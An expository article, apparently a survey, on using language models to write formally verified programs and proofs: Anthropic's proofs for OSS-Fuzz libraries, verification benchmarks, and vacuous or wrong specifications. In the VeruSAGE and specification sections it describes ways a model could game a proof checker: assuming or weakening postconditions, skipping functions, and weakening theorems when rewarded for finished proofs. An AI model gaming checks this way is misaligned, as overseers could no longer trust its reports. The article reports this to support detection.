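The proof fails without the condition `i <= n`, even though the condition looks obvious. We would know only that i is at least n when the loop ends, so s might be the sum up to some larger number. The checker would therefore reject the program even though it is correct. Kamath, Senthilnathan and colleagues point out in *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification* that checking a proposed invariant requires looking only at the loop, not the whole program. A language model can therefore guess an invariant, and a bad guess wastes only the time taken to check it.

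Dafny passes the parts of the proof to an SMT solver as formulas. Formulas that multiply unbounded whole numbers are undecidable in general, so the solver can fail even on code without loops. The developer then has to add intermediate steps. In Lean and Rocq, the kernel receives a proof with every step, so the proof's correctness doesn't depend on a solver.

The proof also depends on the number type. If s is an unsigned 32-bit integer, the sum fits for n = 92,681 but wraps around for n = 92,682. The calculation in the middle part is then wrong, so the proof works only with a precondition that n is at most 92,681. Without this precondition, the proof fails at the addition, where the bug is.

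### What proofs used to cost

Few projects could justify the effort that large verified programs have required. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel whose proof a team in Australia completed in 2009. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about 435 lines of C per person per year. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs for CompCert, the verified C compiler that BeePL uses, are eight times as long as the compiler itself.

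Language models first helped with single proof steps. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert at the formal methods company Galois found that the coding agent Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps alone, but still needed him as its "project manager". Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that proofs suit language models unusually well because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. He expected formal verification to become cheap enough for ordinary software.

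Inc. Russia describes an AI tool that verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500. A similar task had previously taken three people five months.

### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

The largest project so far is a collaboration between Anthropic and Theorem, a company that works on formal verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. People wrote most of the code in these libraries, and Claude wrote the proofs and fixes for bugs it found along the way.

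The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, as Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, notes. OSS-Fuzz is a Google project that tests open-source software by *fuzzing*, or running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each library has one or more fuzz tests, short programs that pass a string of bytes to the library. A fuzz test for an image decoder might look like this:

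```
int fuzz_test(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    decode_image(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

The test fails only if something goes visibly wrong, such as a crash, and doesn't state which image should come out. It is therefore easy to turn into a specification by replacing "for the inputs we tried" with "for every input". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) states the resulting guarantee that, for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Claude proved this for 239 *entry points*, the functions through which the fuzz tests start.

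The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try almost none of them. The input size limit is much looser than the loop bounds in the previous section. A loop that processes a 50 MB file one byte at a time repeats about 50 million times, and the proof has to cover every repetition.

*Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, an article from the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Украина, puts a typical proof at about 600,000 lines and the total at about 180 million, which is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the total at a billion lines, but Smith also gives 180 million. Line counts are a poor measure of difficulty, because a model can write out thousands of routine steps that a person would avoid. The seL4 proof also shows that the kernel does what its specification describes, a much stronger result than showing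 that it doesn't crash. Nobody has to read the 180 million lines, because Rocq's proof checker confirmed that the proofs establish the specifications.

The proofs are about machine code for RISC-V processors, not the source code it was compiled from, so the compiler doesn't have to be trusted. If the compiler made an error, the machine code would contain it and the proof would fail. But a new version of the compiler can produce different machine code from the same source, and the old proof doesn't cover it.

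A proof attempt can lead to a bug in the same way as the overflow in the summing loop. Some step can't be proved, and the conditions under which it fails describe the inputs to look for. РБК-Украина reports that the project found hundreds of bugs, some of which fuzzing had missed for years. They include:

- a counter that could drop below its minimum during decompression and cause a write outside the permitted memory
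- an error in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory
- a read outside the permitted memory that depended on the order of operations on open files
- a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files
- a logic error that let a program get around a restriction on loading files

Fuzzing misses some bugs, such as the one in the image decoder, because fuzzers mostly try short inputs, which they can run many more of in the same time. The logic error is different because a program can load a forbidden file without crashing. A proof that the program never crashes therefore doesn't rule out further errors of this kind unless a fuzz test contains an assertion about such files.

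Claude fixed bugs itself and then wrote new proofs for the corrected programs. The fixes are AI-written code covered by machine-checked proofs, although each is a small change to a program that people designed.

Anthropic also stresses that the verified libraries aren't free of errors. The proofs apply to *single-threaded* programs, which do only one thing at a time. In a program with several threads, the result can depend on which thread runs first, and a proof would have to cover every order. The programs are also *statically linked*, so all the library code they use is in one file. Most Linux programs load shared libraries when they start, and an update can replace these libraries after the proof is finished. The proofs also use a mathematical model of Linux. If the real system handles a request differently from the model, for example when memory runs out, the program may do something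 the proof doesn't cover. Finally, a fuzz test may call only part of a library, and the guarantee doesn't extend to the rest.

x86 processors are much more common than RISC-V processors in servers and laptops, and they run different machine code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof for an x86 program. The proof covers the complete behaviour of a Linux process that runs a statically linked program, including the program's code from glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Leip believes it is the first published proof of this kind. The x86 instruction set is considerably harder to model than RISC-V, and the team used language models guided by human experts.

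Other projects prove things about a simplified description of a program instead of the program itself. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses one by Boris Cherny, who leads the development of Claude Code. He had Claude Opus 5.5 describe one of Anthropic's software toolkits in Lean, which led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but it doesn't establish that the toolkit is correct, because the toolkit can still contain an error that the Lean description left out. Proofs about machine code avoid this particular gap, since they start from the bytes that the processor executes.

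### Programs and proofs from the same model

When a model writes a new program, it can choose a design that is easy to prove correct, such as a formula instead of a loop for the summing function. It also has more to get right, because an error in either the program or the proof leads to rejection.

Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues tested this in September 2025 with a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, a model had to write a program in Dafny, Lean or Verus (a tool for verifying Rust programs), along with everything the checker needed to verify it.

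| Language | Specifications | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

The three sets contain different problems, so the scores aren't a direct comparison of the languages. But the order is plausible, because Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to an SMT solver, while a Lean proof often has to include more of the steps. Adding a description of the task in English made no significant difference. The models in this test are now more than a year old, and scores have risen quickly before. On an older Dafny benchmark, where the model only has to add the missing annotations to a given program, the best result rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

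Researchers at Microsoft saw a similar change. RiSE MSR's *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026) describes their plan to have AI write verified versions of the algorithms in a standard textbook. They worked in F\*, a language for writing programs with proofs, and its extension Pulse, which handles programs that change memory or run in parallel. They had trained models on more than a million lines of such code and proofs, but the models weren't good enough, so the researchers dropped the idea. They returned to it in early 2026, after AI had helped them build eight verified libraries, two for concurrent programs.

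Functions in Lean and Rocq normally need a proof that they stop, and they can't directly read a file or send a message. Developers therefore often prove just the calculations correct in Lean or Rocq, translate them into an ordinary language, and connect them to unverified code that handles files and networks. If the unverified code has an error, the program can still send a correctly calculated refund to the wrong customer.

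### VeruSAGE: proofs for existing system software

*VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that tests only proof writing. It contains 849 tasks from eight Rust projects that experts had already verified with Verus, including operating systems, a memory allocator and storage systems. In each task, the model receives one function or theorem with its specification but without the original proof, and must write a new one.

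One of the simpler examples calculates the largest memory address a processor can use. Its precondition is that addresses have between 32 and 52 bits, and its postcondition is that the result is below 2^52. The human-written proof uses Verus's bit-level reasoning at two points, to show that a subtraction can't go below zero and that the result stays under the limit.

The average task has 947 lines, including 496 lines of specification, compared with 32 lines, including 8 of specification, in an earlier benchmark of small programs. Loops are rare, but one in the operating system Atmosphere needs 149 lines of invariants. An earlier tool using GPT-4o had proved 90% of the small programs. A version of that tool that also gave GPT-4o example proofs proved at most 20% of the tasks in three system projects.

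The best combination of model and agent, which was not the most elaborate, proved over 80% of the 849 tasks, taking 7.2 minutes per task on average. The researchers' own system, which taught models about Verus and made them follow a fixed procedure, helped the small model o4-mini. Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 did better with an ordinary coding agent, a short prompt and unlimited runs of Verus.

The success rate was 83% on the 157 tasks from Atmosphere, whose developers hadn't yet released it, so the models are unlikely to have memorised its proofs. The models also proved 33 of its theorems that the human experts hadn't finished.

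The tasks are still easier than verifying a project from scratch. Human proofs often rely on smaller theorems called *lemmas*. The benchmark removes the proofs of these lemmas but keeps their statements, which the model can use without proving them. Experts have therefore already decided how to divide the work and which intermediate facts would be useful. The benchmark also excludes functions that use some of Verus's most complex features.

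A model can also pass Verus without proving the code correct. Verus lets developers write `assume(...)` to accept a condition without proof while a proof is unfinished. A model could assume the postcondition, weaken it, or mark a function for Verus to skip. The prompt forbids all three, and a separate program compares the model's file with the original to detect them. Anyone who accepts proofs from a model needs such a comparison, because the proof checker relies on the specification and assumptions in the submitted file.

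### Predicting whether a program stops

A model can also give its opinion without a proof. The researchers behind *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* asked five models whether C programs stop on every input. They used 2,328 programs from a 2025 competition for verification tools, along with the competition's scoring rules:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| "Stops", correct | 2 |
| "Can run forever", correct, with valid evidence | 1 |
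| "Can run forever", correct, without valid evidence | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| "Can run forever", wrong | −16 |
| "Stops", wrong | −32 |

These rules reward caution. If a model believes with probability p that a program stops, answering "stops" earns 2p − 32(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 32/34, or about 94%. The researchers therefore asked each model ten times and recorded "unknown" unless all ten answers agreed. With this method, GPT-5 scored 3,520 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, which would have put them in second and third place, behind the specialised tool PROTON.

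The models did much worse when they had to support their answers. To support "can run forever", a model had to give a *witness*, a graph of program states and steps that contains a cycle. In one example, a loop starts with a number between −5 and 5, the number reaches 0, and the loop then repeats forever. A validator uses an SMT solver to check that a real run can follow the witness's path. Only 41.4% of GPT-5's correct "can run forever" answers and 40.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's had a valid witness. The format was rarely the problem. All of GPT-5's witnesses were well formed, but the rejected ones described runs that the validator didn't accept as possible.

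The models never had to give evidence for "stops", the correct answer for about two thirds of the programs. They could have given a number that falls with each repetition, like n − i in the summing loop. Their high scores therefore rest largely on answers that nobody could check without already knowing the solution. All five models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may produce more valid witnesses, but predicting that a program stops would still not prove that it does.

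The difference matters most when an agent can try again. Suppose a model judges whether code is safe and wrongly approves a certain unsafe program 2% of the time, independently on each attempt. An agent that resubmits the program up to 100 times gets it approved with probability 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. If the agent has to supply a proof instead, a correct proof checker, such as Keel, will reject all 100 faulty proofs. The agent's error rate then affects how long the work takes, but not whether an accepted program is safe.

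Informal proofs, which a model writes in ordinary language and which may go unchecked, are closer to predictions. In Anthropic's test with 21 known bugs, Claude Mythos 5 found far more of them by writing informal proofs when it was given the rule the code was supposed to follow. Help Net Security reports a similar increase for ordinary code review, from 11 bugs to 20. Part of the increase may come from the rule showing the model where to look. But the increase also suggests that the model often missed bugs because it lacked information about what the code should do, which a proof checker can't supply.

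## What a passed check leaves open: the specification

A passed check means that a program meets its specification. If the specification is wrong, a wrong program can pass, even if the check covers every possible run and the checker has no errors like those found in the eBPF verifier.

### How wrong programs pass

The following Dafny method is supposed to halve a price if it is below 50 or above 100. Its author typed "and" (`&&`) instead of "or" (`||`) in the precondition:

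```
method Discount(price: int) returns (result: int)
  requires price < 50 && price > 100
  ensures result == price / 2
{
  result := -1;
}
```

Dafny accepts this method. The solver looks for a price that satisfies the precondition and for which the result violates the postcondition. No price is both below 50 and above 100, so there is no counterexample, whatever the method returns. The claim that the method meets its specification is *vacuously true*. If another verified method calls `Discount`, Dafny rejects the call, because no price can satisfy the precondition. But if someone translates `Discount` into Python and calls it from ordinary Python code, it returns −1 without warning.

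Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a benchmark for models that translate mathematics into Lean. One of its statements contains a deliberate error, claiming that 3^(x+2) equals 51 whenever 3^x equals 5, although 9 × 5 is 45. One model, Kimina, translated x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false conclusion became provable. All the specialised translation models in the test made wrong statements provable in this way without flagging the change, and the problem was worst in the models that were best at translating correct statements.

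A precondition that some inputs satisfy may still be too narrow. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for programs with specifications in Lean, describes a task that involves a list and a number k. The model's precondition required k to be less than the number of distinct values in the list, but the task also allowed k to equal that number. A program could therefore pass the check and still fail when the two are equal.

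Postconditions can leave out something essential. This sorting method also passes:

```
method Sort(input: seq<int>) returns (output: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |output| ==> output[i] <= output[j]
{
  output := [];
}
```

The postcondition requires that no item is larger than a later one. An empty list meets this condition, so Dafny accepts a method that discards its input and returns an empty list.

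Even with a good specification, a check can miss an error if it examines a description of the program instead of the program itself. Suppose a TypeScript program numbers its messages by adding 1 to the last number, and a Lean description of the program uses natural numbers. Lean can prove that n + 1 never equals n, so in the description each message has a different number from the one before. But TypeScript normally stores numbers in a 64-bit floating-point format, which can't represent every whole number above 2^53. Adding 1 to 9,007,199,254,740,992 gives 9,007,199,254,740,992 again, so from that point on all messages have the same number.

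Language models make larger errors of this kind. According to Tolmach and Klaus, researchers asked Claude to describe how the database Etcd implements Raft, a protocol that keeps several servers in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper. Its answer passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. A description of another system, ZooKeeper, kept outdated votes that the real program overwrites. The leading models' descriptions scored near 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code.

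### Accepted programs with no postcondition

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often accepted programs have such gaps. They tested two systems, including VCG, an Emergence AI product that they helped build. Both systems use Claude Opus 4.7 to write programs in Dafny, and a compiler translates the accepted programs into Python or Rust. The tasks are short programming exercises, and each system attempted each one ten times.

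The specification is in a separate file that defines named conditions, such as `MaxCorrect` for a program that finds the largest number in a list. The study distinguishes three kinds of failure:

- Dafny rejects the program.
- Dafny accepts the program, but none of its postconditions uses a condition from the specification file.
- A postcondition does use such a condition, but the condition doesn't express what the task requires.

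A simple search of the program's structure detects the second kind in under 10 milliseconds. Vempaty and colleagues applied it to their reproduction of a system that Yue Li and colleagues presented in 2025, which produces Python:

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 164 | 228 | 1,055 |
| Programs | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 1,625 (99.1%) | 2,217 (97.2%) | 9,731 (92.2%) |
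| Share of accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Share of accepted programs with a postcondition that uses the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The 1.9% is about 31 of the 1,625 accepted HumanEval programs. The other 98.1% did not necessarily pass an empty check, because a postcondition such as `r == 2 * x` can describe the result completely without using a name from the specification file. Conversely, a postcondition can use a named condition that is always true and so requires nothing.

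Of the accepted HumanEval programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, which is the closest we have to a measure of how many passes were empty. Even these passes had some value, because Dafny still checked that the programs stop and don't read past the end of an array. But it proved nothing general about their results.

The prompt probably contributed to this. Its example, which Vempaty and colleagues copied from the original system, has no postcondition and instead uses `expect` statements to test the result for particular inputs. Dafny assumes during verification that these tests will succeed, and runs them only when the program runs. The study didn't try other prompts or models, so its percentages describe this system, not model-written Dafny in general.

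Nevertheless, 92.6% of the 1,640 HumanEval programs passed the benchmark's original tests. Only 1,270 (77.4%) passed HumanEval+, which has about 80 times as many tests for the same tasks. Dafny accepted 1,625 programs, so at least 355 of those must have failed one or more HumanEval+ tests.

### Proofs of the wrong specification

VCG rejects a program if none of its postconditions uses the specification. Emergence AI introduced this rule after an internal audit found that about 27% of accepted components had no such postcondition. Emergence AI's blog post *VCG* says these components only had to meet trivial requirements. The later paper is more cautious and says only that they lacked a reference to the specification.

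The rule doesn't catch a specification that is too weak, as in this simplified version of an example from the paper:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) {
  result >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

For the list [5, 3, 7], this method returns 0 instead of 7. Its postcondition uses `MaxCorrect`, and 0 is at least 0, so the method passes both VCG's rule and Dafny's check.

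Vempaty and colleagues looked for this third kind of failure in VCG's Rust programs by running hidden tests on those in which every component had passed both checks. On 208 tasks, 124 of 1,080 programs failed (11.5%). On 687 tasks from VeriContest, a benchmark of competition problems, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.8%). Wrong specifications could explain these failures, but so could errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust or in the tests, and the study doesn't separate these causes.

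The remaining 1,316 VeriContest programs had a proof and passed the hidden tests. The researchers then tested their specifications with Post2Exe, which turns a postcondition into a small program and checks that it accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones. Only 535 programs passed this check and met the benchmark's other requirements, which include having the right precondition. Most of the programs that had a proof and passed the hidden tests therefore had a faulty specification.

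Writing a specification first can make the program worse. On three Python benchmarks, VCG's programs were 14 to 16 percentage points less likely to pass the tests than programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote directly, without verification. Emergence AI attributes this to specifications that misstate the task, since VCG then looks for a program that meets the wrong specification. It also suspects that Claude had memorised some solutions, which would help Claude more when it writes the program directly.

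### What the 16 fixes establish

Boris Cherny's experiment with Lean, which led to 16 fixes in one of Anthropic's toolkits, shows that formal methods can be useful even if nobody has reviewed the specification. The experiment took only a couple of short prompts, and some of the fixes were for errors that depend on the order in which operations happen to run.

A developer can confirm a bug found this way without trusting the Lean description, by reproducing it in the real program. Pi's *agent-formal-verify*, a package for coding agents based on Cherny's method, has the agent trace each counterexample to lines of source code and help reproduce the bug.

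A successful proof is harder to confirm because it depends on the description. Someone also has to choose what to prove. For a queue that several threads share, the property could be that items leave in the order they arrived, or that no operation touches invalid memory. Tolmach and Klaus add that an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the theorem instead of finding the bug.

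Having another model review the specification helps only partly. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications for Verus. In another, an agent wrote graduate-level mathematical statements in Lean, of which 89.5% compiled but only 60.5% had the intended meaning.

Tolmach and Klaus, of the verification company Runtime Verification, recommend generating the description with a translator that follows exact rules for the programming language. Correcting a wrong rule fixes every translation that uses it, while correcting a description written by a language model fixes only that description.

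### Testing a specification with wrong answers

Developers can test a specification much as they test a program. To test a precondition, they can look for an input that satisfies it. No input satisfies the precondition of `Discount`. To test a postcondition, they can break the program on purpose and see whether the postcondition rejects its output. The table applies four sorting specifications to outputs for the input [3, 1, 3]. The first three outputs come from broken programs, and the last is correct.

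| Output | Ordered | Ordered, same length | Ordered, same length, same set of values | Ordered, each value as often as in the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [] | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| [0, 0, 0] | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| [1, 1, 3] | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| [1, 3, 3] | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

Only the last specification rejects all the wrong outputs, but it can still be too weak for some uses. If a program sorts customer records by name, the specification allows two customers with the same name to appear in either order, and it sets no limit on running time.

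RiSE MSR's *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (2026) uses the verifier to test a specification. In one test, which calls a sorting function on [3, 1, 2], the verifier has to prove that the result is [1, 2, 3]. It checks the call using only the function's specification, not its code. If the specification required only ordered output, the proof would fail because an empty list would also meet that requirement. An impossible precondition would also make the proof fail, because the verifier has to prove that [3, 1, 2] satisfies it.

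The sorting function's actual specification requires ordered output, the same items as the input and a limited number of steps. This looks reasonable, but RiSE MSR warns that even careful readers can miss subtle gaps in such definitions. Benchmarks have started to include similar tests. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a semantic check for its 77 classical algorithms so that a vacuous proof doesn't count as a success.

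Tests cover only the cases someone has chosen. They also require knowing which outputs are wrong, and a model that has misread the task may choose tests that fit its misreading.

### Users and older programs as a reference

Users can correct a misreading if they can read the specification, as with Astrogator's query language. There is little evidence on how reliably they do so, since the human study by Yuan and colleagues was very small. Longer specifications are also harder to read, and those in VeruSAGE often run to hundreds of lines.

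Developers can sometimes use existing code as the specification instead of writing a new one. Anthropic did this with fuzz tests in its proofs about open-source libraries. If a model's task is to speed up a program or translate it into another language, the old version can serve as the specification. For short code without loops, an SMT solver can compare both versions on every input, as Alive2 does for compiler rewrites. For larger programs, *differential fuzzing* runs both versions on the same automatically generated inputs and reports any difference.

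Tolmach and Klaus also recommend differential fuzzing to compare a program with its formal description, if the description can run. They call it a low-effort way to catch some translation errors, though not a proof of equivalence, and give no figures on how many errors it catches.

The older program may also contain errors, and a comparison would require the new version to repeat them. If the new version adds a feature, the older program has nothing to compare that feature with. A second version written for comparison helps only if it is independent of the first. If one model writes both and misreads the instructions the same way each time, the two versions can agree on every input and both be wrong.

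### Specifications for the physical world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-part design for providing formal guarantees about what AI systems do in the physical world. A world model describes the effects an AI system's output would have, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the output against both.

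Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, objected that proofs apply to systems of symbols with complete rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology don't have such rules. He gave the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified properties of its software, but this proved nothing about the landing, which could still have failed because of a defective transistor.

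Dickson argued that the problem is worse for the risks that matter most. To prove that a machine for making DNA can't produce anything harmful, we would have to define harm and predict what a new virus would do in a human body. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly objected, in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that such predictions are far beyond today's microbiology. He supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other AI safety work.

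Dickson also wrote that most advocates of the approach expect to guarantee failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replied that this misdescribes the proposal, because the safety specification can include probabilities. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, makes the same point and gives the example of a guarantee that a component has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C.

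The reply adds that the world model doesn't have to be exact. It can predict just that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, and any proof that relies on this limit is valid as long as the real temperature stays below it. The eBPF verifier uses ranges of values in the same way. If measurements contradict the model, a monitor can switch to a simpler backup system.

The reply corrects Dickson on the 0% claim, but the property is still hard to state. A guarantee that the probability of harm is at most 1% needs a definition of harm as much as a 0% guarantee does. Wider ranges make a world model easier to justify but cause more false rejections, and a model that allows every outcome would make the verifier reject everything. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reader asks how anyone could specify that an AI system doesn't exploit human psychology. Another comment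 calls it "risible" to think that useful models of this kind are feasible.

Narrower properties are much easier to state. For example, a specification could require that a DNA synthesizer never make a sequence on a given list. Sequences can be written as strings of letters, so a program can check each order against the list. But a slightly altered sequence may be just as dangerous without being on the list, and a synthesizer that makes it still meets the specification.
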